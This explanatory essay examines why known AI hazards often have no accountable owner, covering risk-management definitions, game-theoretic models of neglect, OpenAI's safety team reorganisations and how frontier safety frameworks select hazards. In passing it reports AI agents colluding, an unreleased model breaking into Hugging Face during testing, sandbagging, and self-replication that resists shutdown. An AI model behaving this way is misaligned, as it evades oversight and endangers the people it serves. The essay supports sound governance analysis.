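# Known AI hazards that no organisation owns

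## What does it mean for an organisation to own a hazard?

An artificial intelligence (AI) hazard is a source of possible harm in an AI system, in the way people use it, or in interactions between systems. Researchers have documented many of these hazards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks in the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). But documenting a hazard does not oblige anyone to reduce it, and only some entries have an organisation whose job is to make the harm less likely.

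A chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. Before Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it tested the model underlying both against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the making of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, concludes that the model reached CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. Fable, which is open to everyone, therefore has filters against dangerous biology requests, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the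 company kept this arrangement two months later.

Anthropic ran these tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a developer's published rules for which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had its Preparedness Framework since December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the company concluded that a model named Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, the framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

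Failures can also arise between AI agents. An agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act and check the result over many steps. When agents from different companies interact, they may collude, or pass an error along until it does real damage, even though neither company intended it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

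*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found only one that acknowledged multi-agent risks. Using a further sample, it estimated the share among the largest thousand at about 0.1%, with an upper bound of 2.8%. Of the same 100 companies, 35 acknowledged the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, a broad category that includes biological weapons. The difference is wide, although a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and the sample excluded several leading developers because they had no listed shares.

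### Hazards, risks and owners

Most of the vocabulary comes from risk management. The standard glossary is *Risk management* (2022) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full. ISO defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" and a risk owner as the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk".

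ISO's definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, fits AI less well. The glossary covers risks that organisations themselves face. For a company that sells a chatbot, a lawsuit over an injured user is plainly a risk, but the injury itself is a risk only to the extent that the company's objectives include the user's welfare. ISO allows for this in a note that ties objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties. Still, since much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, it is simpler to define risk as the likelihood and severity of the harm a hazard may cause, whoever suffers it.

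An owner is an organisation, or a named part of one, that is accountable for reducing a hazard and has the authority and means to do so. The means are an addition to ISO's wording, needed because a safety team with full authority but only two employees will not reduce a hazard very much. A joint industry body with a budget and rules it could enforce would also qualify, because ISO counts partnerships, public authorities and combinations of bodies as organisations.

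The MIT-led expert study started from responsibility instead. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists to rate how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing each of 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, which means that participants answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Responsibility had three parts:

- Obligation is the extent to which an actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
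- Capability is the extent to which it has the specialised skills and resources to do so.
- Causal influence is the extent to which it causes or contributes to the harm.

Elsewhere, the study uses the last of these, causal influence, in a different sense, assigning it to whoever allows the harm by failing to act. A cloud company, for example, might be able to halt a runaway agent that it did nothing to set off. The participants also gave a single score for all three parts together, a limitation acknowledged in the study, so the ratings cannot show when an actor has some parts but not others. Those cases matter for ownership because a hazard can easily go unattended when the actor with the skill to address it has no duty to do so and the actor with the duty has no influence over it.

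Whether an organisation owns a hazard also depends on how broadly the hazard is defined. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, argues that companies can each reduce the hazards in their own component without reducing harm, because harm often comes from the way components interact. In its example, Hurricane Katrina, a levee failure led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but crumbling infrastructure and depleted public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. An agency responsible for the levee may not be responsible for those other causes.

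### The organisations that could be owners

Developers build the models. Some, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make general-purpose models, while others, such as Tesla, build systems for one industry. Deployers, which include Walmart and almost every other large company, use AI systems in their own work or products. Infrastructure providers supply the chips, cloud computing or data that models depend on. A single company can have several of these roles.

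Organisations differ a good deal in what they can do about a hazard. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that diagnoses skin cancer with an image-recognition model that is less accurate on darker skin. The hospital controls how its doctors use the model but had no say in how the developer trained it.

Outside industry, regulators write and enforce binding rules, and standards bodies such as ISO publish documents that usually bind a company only when a law or a contract adopts them. Outside evaluators test models and report what they find. Three of them (the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design) examined the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such evaluators may know more about a hazard than anyone else, but they are poor candidates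 for owner because they cannot retrain the model or stop a launch.

### Four questions

Accountability, authority and the three parts of responsibility reduce to a test of four questions: who must act, who can act, who pays, and who answers for failure.

The duty to act corresponds to obligation, and an organisation often has it because of its causal influence. The ability to act includes both skill and authority over the thing that needs changing. Payment is a separate question here because the usual definitions partly obscure it. The MIT-led study includes resources under capability, and ISO's term "risk financing" refers to money set aside for losses, not money spent on preventing them. An organisation owns a hazard when it must act, can act and answers for failure. The money can come from elsewhere, as it does for a taxpayer-funded regulator, provided it comes reliably.

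AI help with biological weapons meets this test fairly well, at least for Anthropic's own models. Anthropic must act because it has publicly committed itself to regular tests against catastrophic risk thresholds, and it maintains a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules that apply to it. It can act because it trains the model, runs the filters and decides who gets access. Developers can also act without definitive evidence that safeguards are necessary, as OpenAI did when it switched on its biological safeguards for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

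Anthropic also pays, though not alone. The filters on Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and hand the request to another model, as Help Net Security reports, so honest biologists bear part of the cost. (In early testing the company recorded about 40% fewer such blocks than with Fable 5.1.)

Accountability for failure is the weakest part of the case. If a Claude model did help someone build a weapon, it would be clear that Anthropic's tests had missed the danger. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds, runs most of the evaluations in-house and makes the launch decision, with outside testers contributing evidence. Anthropic also owns the hazard only for its own models. It has no authority over other developers' models, so several organisations may each own part of the wider hazard, weapons help from any AI model, without any of them owning all of it.

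Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent, running on models from different developers, push each other into a long series of ruinous orders. Reid and colleagues sensibly hold that some identifiable party should answer for every agent, but that duty applies to individual agents, and this loss arose from the interaction between them. Specialists disagree about how far upstream the duty to act should extend. Saeri and colleagues report a dispute over whether infrastructure providers should be responsible for multi-agent risks. They regard it as a dispute about values, which more data would not settle.

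Who can act depends on where the two agents meet. In an online marketplace, the operator can set terms for every participant and keep shared records, and it might well become the hazard's owner if somebody held it to account. On the open internet, no organisation has authority over both sides. In either setting, companies have less reason to pay for shared logs or a register of agent identities because much of the benefit would go to others. Responsibility for a failure is also hard to assign, since each company can blame the other's agent and some failures have no single faulty step for an investigator to find.

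So the hazard has a possible owner in the marketplace but none on the open internet. It is unclear how much harm this has done so far. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies seldom connect their agents on purpose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries back, describes the evidence of such failures in deployed systems as limited.

### What an ownership gap is, and what it is not

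An ownership gap exists when a hazard is known but has no owner. The phrase appears mostly in business writing about who inside a firm answers for AI. In a typical example, *The new AI risk problem no one leader fully owns*, Cooper, an executive at the vendor Fusion Risk Management, describes security, compliance and operations departments that each had their own area of responsibility until AI spread across all of them. A chief executive can close such a gap by naming an owner and giving them a budget. The question of who owns an AI hazard also has to cover gaps between firms, between firms and regulators, and between states, which are harder to close because often nobody is in a position to name an owner.

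It helps to keep the term narrow, because several other problems resemble an ownership gap and need different remedies.

One reason a hazard may have no owner is that nobody has described it yet, and the remedy for that is research. Failures between AI agents have already been described. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests, gives them their own category, which includes collusion, cascading errors and information leaks. They are known hazards, even though it is still uncertain how often they happen.

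An owner can also manage a hazard badly. Anthropic tests whether its models could run political influence campaigns on their own. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test relied on simulated people as targets and appeared saturated (so easy that it no longer separates strong models). The test is poor, but Anthropic is clearly responsible for replacing it, so this hazard needs better management rather than a new owner.

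Sometimes several organisations each have the duty and the means to address a hazard, but disagree about who should lead. This overlap wastes effort, though it can also be useful, because one organisation's safeguards may catch what another's miss. The danger is that responsibility shared among many ends up with none, which Saeri and colleagues call an accountability sink. One way to tell whether a disputed hazard has an owner is to imagine that all the parties but one walk away. If the remaining party would have to act, and could, the hazard has owners who disagree. If whichever party remained would lack the authority or the means to act, none of them owns the hazard.

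A nominal owner is an organisation that somebody has named as responsible for a hazard but that lacks the authority, the means or a method to reduce it. This case is the hardest to spot because the hazard appears to be covered. Inside a firm, the nominal owner might be a security department that the board has put in charge of trust in AI but that cannot see which tools other departments use. Between firms, it might be a company that accepts responsibility for whatever its agent does on the open internet. The company cannot inspect the other agents its agent deals with, and testing its own agent is not enough because, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* points out, safety evaluations of single agents cannot predict what emerges when agents interact. A contract that names such a company as responsible settles who pays after a failure but may do little to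 prevent one.

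## Why does a hazard that many people know about stay unowned?

A hazard can go without an owner even when nobody doubts that it is real. Social scientists and lawyers worked out most of the reasons before AI was a pressing concern, while studying government departments, bystanders at accidents and suburban sprawl. The reasons are easy to confuse because they all lead to inaction, but a remedy for one can be useless for another.

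### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government. He wrote that so many officials contribute to a policy, in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. One official supplies the figures, another drafts the order and a minister signs it. Each can say, often truthfully, that the policy would have gone ahead without them.

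Thompson rejected the two usual answers to the problem of many hands. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing. Collective responsibility blames everyone, and so treats the person who gave the order and the clerk who typed it alike. He preferred to ask whether each person's action or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. His conclusion is close to the opposite of the view that nobody is responsible, which people often cite the problem to support. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are more optimistic still. They consider it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility, and trace the mistake to the methods philosophers have used.

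Fairly dividing the blame for past harm from an AI hazard would not necessarily give the hazard an owner, because an owner has to prevent the next case. An inquiry might give each of six companies a fair share of the blame for an accident and still leave none of them with the authority to stop another one.

*TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Critch and Russell, classifies society-wide risks from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. It uses a fault tree, a safety engineering method that starts with the outcome to avoid and keeps dividing the possible causes until the branches cover every case. Five of the six resulting types assume identifiable creators, and differ in what those creators intended and whether the technology served their intentions. The other type, which *TASRA* lists first, is "diffusion of responsibility",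 meaning harm from automated processes for which no single institution is primarily responsible. Critch and Russell included it partly as a precaution, because an earlier taxonomy had assumed that every AI system has creators with one shared intention. There may be no such intention when several systems built for different purposes interact.

Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread. It helped that shares are traded on exchanges, whose operators have authority over everyone who trades there. No operator has similar authority over AI agents that meet on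 the open internet.

### Mismatched mandates

When companies cannot take charge of a hazard, a government may not either, because governments divide their work among regulators. Each regulator has a mandate, the set of matters it is formally charged with, and some problems do not fit any regulator's mandate. *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the legal scholar William Buzbee, describes the consequences.

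The name "regulatory commons" alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains the full value of an extra cow while everyone shares the damage. In Buzbee's version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and regulators neglect it instead of overusing it. In urban sprawl, one of his cases, towns control zoning, other levels of government pay for roads, and no authority is in charge of the overall pattern. A regulator that took on such a problem would use up its own budget and political goodwill on something it only partly controls, and would share any credit with the others. If it doesn't act, it can correctly point out that others have powers too. Citizens who want action do not know whom to press for it.

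*TASRA* gives an AI example in one of its fictional stories. Scientists release a free algorithm that uses public and purchasable data to answer questions about people. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past convicts struggle to find work, and some of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people. News of the arrests reaches social media, and the algorithm learns from it. Courts and regulators try to ban the technology on privacy grounds but fail because the information is public.

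Most countries have a body that could look at part of this problem. An employment regulator could examine the hiring, a police oversight body the arrests and a privacy regulator the data. But the harm comes from the loop connecting hiring, arrests and data, and each body could reasonably argue that the loop begins outside its remit. This point holds even if no such case has happened, though we can't tell from the story how common the problem is.

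Critch and Russell contrast the regulation of algorithms with that of lead in food. The amount of lead in any one meal is too small for the person eating it to notice, but it builds up and damages mental health. The US Food and Drug Administration has a mandate wide enough to deal with this. It classifies and tests products and requires shops to keep legible records. In 2023, Critch and Russell found no US body with a similarly wide mandate for algorithms. Some places had laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy act, but Critch and Russell feared that such laws might only determine where harmful algorithms operate.

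Shared jurisdiction can lead agencies to neglect an issue, but they also compete for control of it when it is popular and success would be easy to claim. Buzbee's account fits best when the work is costly, the result is uncertain and nobody could take much credit for it.

### Waiting for others

A driver on a busy road passes a broken traffic light and considers reporting it, but decides that one of the hundreds of other drivers who have seen it has probably called already. If they all reason this way, nobody calls. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) uses this example to introduce the volunteer's dilemma, a game devised by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), Diekmann linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's term for bystanders at an emergency leaving one another to help.

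Suppose ten developers' agents exchange messages through the same free software, which has a flaw that lets one agent impersonate another. Any of the ten developers could fix it, and one fix would protect them all. In Diekmann's notation, there are N actors. If at least one acts, everyone gains a benefit U, and each actor that acts loses K. If nobody acts, everyone gets zero. Because U is greater than K, every developer would rather fix the flaw than leave it unfixed, but would prefer that another developer did it.

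Call q the chance that any one developer waits. A developer that acts gets U − K, whatever the others do. A developer that waits gets U unless all the other N − 1 wait as well, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Its average gain is therefore U × (1 − q^(N−1)). Everyone acting is not stable, since each developer would then prefer to wait, and everyone waiting is not stable either. If all of them behave alike, the only stable point is where acting and waiting are equally good:

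U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). Nobody makes the repair when all N developers wait, and the chance of that is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the repair costs a fifth of what it is worth to each developer, so that K/U = 0.2.

| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
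| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Going from two developers to ten makes neglect about four times as likely. Adding more hardly raises the likelihood, because the chance that nobody acts can never exceed K/U, here 20%. So in this game, even a very large crowd is not certain to neglect a hazard. The cost of the repair matters more than the number of developers. If the repair cost each developer four-fifths of its value to them, the chance that nobody acts would be 64% with two developers and 78% with ten.

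The game also has N other stable outcomes. In each, one particular developer makes the repair and the others rely on it. These outcomes are better for the group, because the repair always happens and only one developer has to do the work. But Diekmann (1993) points out in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that actors usually cannot reach them without some coordination. Naming an owner provides essentially this coordination, because one developer then knows that the others will not act, and the others know that they don't need to.

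The calculation assumes that all the actors know about the hazard, agree on what removing it is worth and would need the same money and effort to remove it. It also assumes that they choose once, at the same time, without talking to each other, and that one actor is enough to remove the hazard. Real developers can talk, see what others have done and change their minds, which should make neglect less likely. But some safeguards need many participants, such as a shared log of what agents do, which is of little use if only one company keeps it.

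Laboratory results support only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, paid people to play the game in groups of different sizes. As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But contrary to the prediction, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. They explain that people calculate imperfectly, so their choices are partly random, and a larger group has more people who might volunteer when, under the theory, they should hold back.

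Another reason for hope is that some people seem to want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave $10 to every member of a group except one, and asked whether somebody would give up a small sum so that the unlucky member received money too. Subjects had 30 seconds, and could volunteer at the first possible moment, at the last or not at all. Some chose the first moment even when many others could have helped. They made up 22% of subjects when helping was anonymous and cost $1, and 15% when it cost $4. When the experimenters publicly identified the person who paid, the shares were 36% and 19%. A random group of ten would contain no such person about one time in five if they made up 15% of actors, and about one time in ninety if they made up 36%.

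This may not apply well to companies, which have shareholders and usually much more than $4 at stake. The AI organisations most like these eager volunteers are probably the charities and university groups that build tests for neglected hazards, but these groups cannot make a developer change its model.

#### When the actors are unequal

Actors also differ in how much they would gain and how easily they can act. In the equilibrium derived above, those with more to gain, or who can act more easily, are less likely to act. This is because each actor's chance of waiting is whatever keeps the others undecided. An actor that can help easily remains undecided only if the others are quite likely to act, so the others must act more often and the strong actor less. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders watch someone drown, and the two who can't swim are each more likely to jump in than the one who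 can, even though the swimmer could help more easily.

Diekmann did not believe that people behave like this, and tested it on students in Mannheim, 301 of whom showed that they understood the game. In one two-person version, the benefit was 100 points, and a strong player lost 10 points by acting while a weak player lost 50. Only 5% of strong players waited, compared with 81% of weak ones. This fits the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a prominent solution, in which everybody expects the swimmer to go because they can all see who the swimmer is.

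The pattern was less clear in groups of five. The strong player lost 40 points by volunteering, everyone else lost 50, and 70% of the strong players waited. When all five players stood to lose the same amount, 72% waited. A small advantage does not seem to make anyone the obvious volunteer when several others are present. This suggests that, without outside help, a company may take ownership of a hazard found mostly in its own product, but a hazard spread over ten similar products may stay unowned, even if one of the companies is slightly better placed than the rest.

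The formula does not apply when no actor gains enough to cover the cost. Suppose each of the ten developers would gain $10 million from the repair, which costs $15 million. Each does better by waiting, whatever the others do, so nobody acts, although the repair would be worth $100 million to the group. They could split the bill at $1.5 million each, but someone would have to organise that and deal with those who refuse to pay. If one of them gained $20 million from the repair, it would pay for it alone and the other nine would benefit for free.

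### Costs that fall on others

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone who could remove the hazard wants it gone, but many AI hazards harm people who have no part in the decisions that create them. Economists call this kind of harm an external cost. Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), gave the example of railway engines whose sparks set fire to woods the railway does not own.

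Suppose a developer could prevent $50 million of harm by spending $10 million on extra testing. If $48 million of the harm would fall on strangers, and the developer would bear only $2 million through lawsuits and lost customers, the testing would lose it $8 million. This developer can do perfectly well if nobody prevents the harm, unlike the driver at the traffic light, who hopes that somebody else will step in.

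Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips the testing can release its model earlier or sell it for less. *TASRA* describes an extreme case in another fictional story, "The Production Web". Companies start handing management over to AI because it works well. Some insist on keeping humans in essential roles, but they cannot match their automated competitors on price and fall behind. Fast companies prefer to trade with each other, and eventually a group of fully automated firms supplies most of what people need and has no commercial reason to protect them. People never agree on when to slow down. The story is speculative as a forecast, but it shows how competition differs from the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough. In the story, each company that holds back loses its customers to one that does not, and the hazard remains as large as before.

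OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of the GPT-4o model before launch, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). Two years later, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened greatly, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Neither report proves that rivalry set the timetable, but any developer that tests for longer does lose time on the market.

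Developers sometimes accept such costs. Anthropic's biology filters, for example, block some legitimate questions from paying customers. A company may accept these costs because a disaster would ruin it, because the law requires it or because its staff care about the outcome. The external-cost explanation is strongest for harms that are spread thinly over many outsiders and hard to trace to one product, since these seldom lead to a lawsuit or a scandal.

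### Losing an owner

A hazard can also lose its owner when a company closes a team or narrows its mandate, the staff move to other work, and nobody takes over the question they used to study.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. When the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, he announced that OpenAI was disbanding it. Fortune quoted him as saying that its staff were being "distributed among other teams". Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. A close colleague of his resigned soon afterwards and told staff she could no longer see a place for that kind of work inside the company.

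The remaining team with the most similar purpose was Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had created a month earlier to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded that team too in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". He held that post for less than six months and made no complaint about the company when he announced his departure in July. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that he had been considering the move for some time and thought it possible to work on AI safety outside a leading laboratory. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not then said whether anyone would replace him.

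In less than two years, OpenAI went from two teams working on broad questions about AGI to one person, and then to nobody it has publicly named. It may have given the work to people it has not named, but outsiders cannot hold anyone to account for the work if they don't know who is responsible for it.

The company says it reorganised because safety work belongs closer to the people who build the models. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under the vice president in charge of research and alignment. In a statement reproduced by PYMNTS, Chen said this would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

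A dispute the following month shows that closing a team does not necessarily leave a hazard without an owner. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. In a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for particular subjects. But Jan Leike, who led a different safety team at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products".

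TNW also gives the case for splitting up a central team. Such a team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and its members may be too far from the engineers to change anything. Early in August, after the team had reportedly closed, OpenAI still slowed the release of a model because its cyberattack skills had reached the company's critical threshold. Someone evidently still had the authority to act on that hazard. It is less clear who would act on a hazard that is not on the list of subjects, or that falls between two of them. A company divided by subject can end up with a small-scale version of Buzbee's regulatory commons.

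One source told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to MEXC. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a huge independent safety department. The comparison is partly fair, but car crashes and rocket explosions are easy to see and to trace to the manufacturer. If a chatbot slowly harms some of its users, engineers who all share the job of safety may each assume that a colleague is looking into it.

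### Which remedy fits which cause

The usual remedy is to name an owner, which is a good one for the volunteer's dilemma because the named company already gains from acting and mainly needs to know that nobody else will. Public credit should also help if companies respond to it anything like Bergstrom's subjects did.

When the cost of a hazard falls on people outside the company, assigning the hazard to that company makes it an owner in name only, because it still loses money by reducing the hazard. Liability for the harm, a charge or a subsidy would change its decision. If competition is the obstacle, a rule has to bind the company's rivals as well, or the hazard will move to whichever developer is exempt.

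The problem of many hands requires someone with authority over the interaction, such as the operator of a marketplace where agents trade, and records that show what each party did. The title of Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, indicates that he later turned from judging individuals to the way organisations are built. Where mandates are mismatched, a legislature, or whoever else sets them, needs to extend one or appoint a lead regulator. Larger budgets for the existing regulators would not close the gap between them. Lost owners are the easiest problem to remedy, because a company could refuse to close a safety team until a named person has accepted each of its tasks, and publish the list.

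Most hazards stay unowned for more than one reason, so it helps to ask what would make a particular company act. If it acts once it learns that nobody else will, it was waiting for someone else to do it. If it acts when someone else offers to pay, the cost was the problem. A company that wants to act and has the money but still cannot lacks authority. Some companies would decline even with the money and the authority, because they do not think the hazard is serious.

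A sceptic would say that this last group is large, and that many apparent ownership gaps are really disagreements about the facts. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a possible harm of $100 million. A company that puts the chance of harm at 50% should buy the safeguard, and one that puts it at 10% should not, even if it would bear the whole loss itself. The second company looks negligent from outside. The dispute at xAI was partly a disagreement of this kind. Former staff said that Musk regarded safety measures as a form of censorship, and someone with that view will think the product is better without a content filter. The sceptic would gather better evidence before appointing owners, to avoid spending money on hazards that may turn out to be minor.

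This is a fair objection to any list of unowned hazards that includes everything somebody has worried about. It is weaker as a general explanation, because someone has to gather the evidence. If one company paid to find out how often agents from different companies cause each other to fail, all of them would learn the answer, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. The companies that would have to pay for a safeguard also have a motive to find the existing evidence unconvincing. A threshold fixed in advance can limit such doubt, as it did when OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards for Astra. If nobody has devised a test, the disagreement can go on indefinitely.

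## Why are measurable and catastrophic hazards chosen first?

A test with a threshold fixed in advance can settle whether a company has to act on a hazard, so it matters which hazards get one. Developers make that choice in their frontier safety frameworks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for choosing the hazards the company watches most closely. OpenAI based these criteria partly on a similar framework from Meta.

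### The five criteria

The framework deals with capabilities, the things a model can do or help a person to do. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning that there is a believable account of how the capability would cause harm above a set amount;
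- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A severity threshold is the amount of harm above which a rule or framework applies. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

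Help with biological weapons meets all five criteria fairly easily. A model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, which no search engine could do in 2021. OpenAI thinks a new agent as dangerous as the worst existing ones could kill millions, and nobody can undo an epidemic. The company also has tests that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release, and check whether the model can use outside tools, for instance to order ingredients online.

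Two other capabilities passed: help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research and so the arrival of its successors.

### What tracking changes

OpenAI has to test any model that might reach a threshold in a tracked category before releasing it. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI has promised not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, so it needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees their decision.

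OpenAI has separate research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for its tracked categories. They include sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and autonomous replication, when a model copies itself and resists being shut down. For these, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might happen, work on better measurements and publish summaries where feasible. A worrying result can lead to stricter requirements for a model that has already reached High in a tracked category, but a research category has no threshold of its own that would delay a launch.

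OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows how much measurability counts. In 2023 the company tracked them together with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list. OpenAI had concluded that it could not fully study the hazard outside a classified setting, because much of the expertise needed to build a working bomb is secret. It also cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

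Whether OpenAI lists a hazard at all depends largely on how severe it is, and which of the two lists it goes on depends in large part on whether it can be measured. A hazard that could kill thousands but has no good test goes on the research list. OpenAI leaves hazards off both lists if it does not consider them severe enough, even if it can measure them.

### A rewrite under way

These criteria may not last. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. During a test, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra also appeared close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described a complete rewrite of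 the rules.

OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was more modest. In it, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together new training and release safeguards for monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended). The announcement does not mention how OpenAI chooses hazards. Nearly six weeks later, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, this time with an emphasis on structured arguments that a training run is safe.

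OpenAI used the old categories at least until mid-November, and a replacement had apparently not appeared by then. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on the same three tracked capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and the larger one was the first that OpenAI had released at High for self-improvement. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

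Since the planned changes mostly concern better protection against hazards already on the list, they may do little for the ones left off it.

### How persuasion left the list

Persuasion is the clearest case of a hazard that OpenAI tracked and then dropped. The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes so much human effort, as in a long doorstep conversation or a well-made podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort.

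OpenAI defined four levels of persuasiveness. At the low level, a model is about as persuasive as a poor article. At medium, it is as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. At high, it is as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. At critical, it can persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

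OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. By April 2025 its recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A rise to high could have stopped a release. OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework without adding it to the research categories. It also abolished the low and medium levels for every hazard, explaining that they had played no part in its actual work. After these changes, no persuasion score could delay a launch under the framework, though there is no evidence that OpenAI made them to avoid a bad score.

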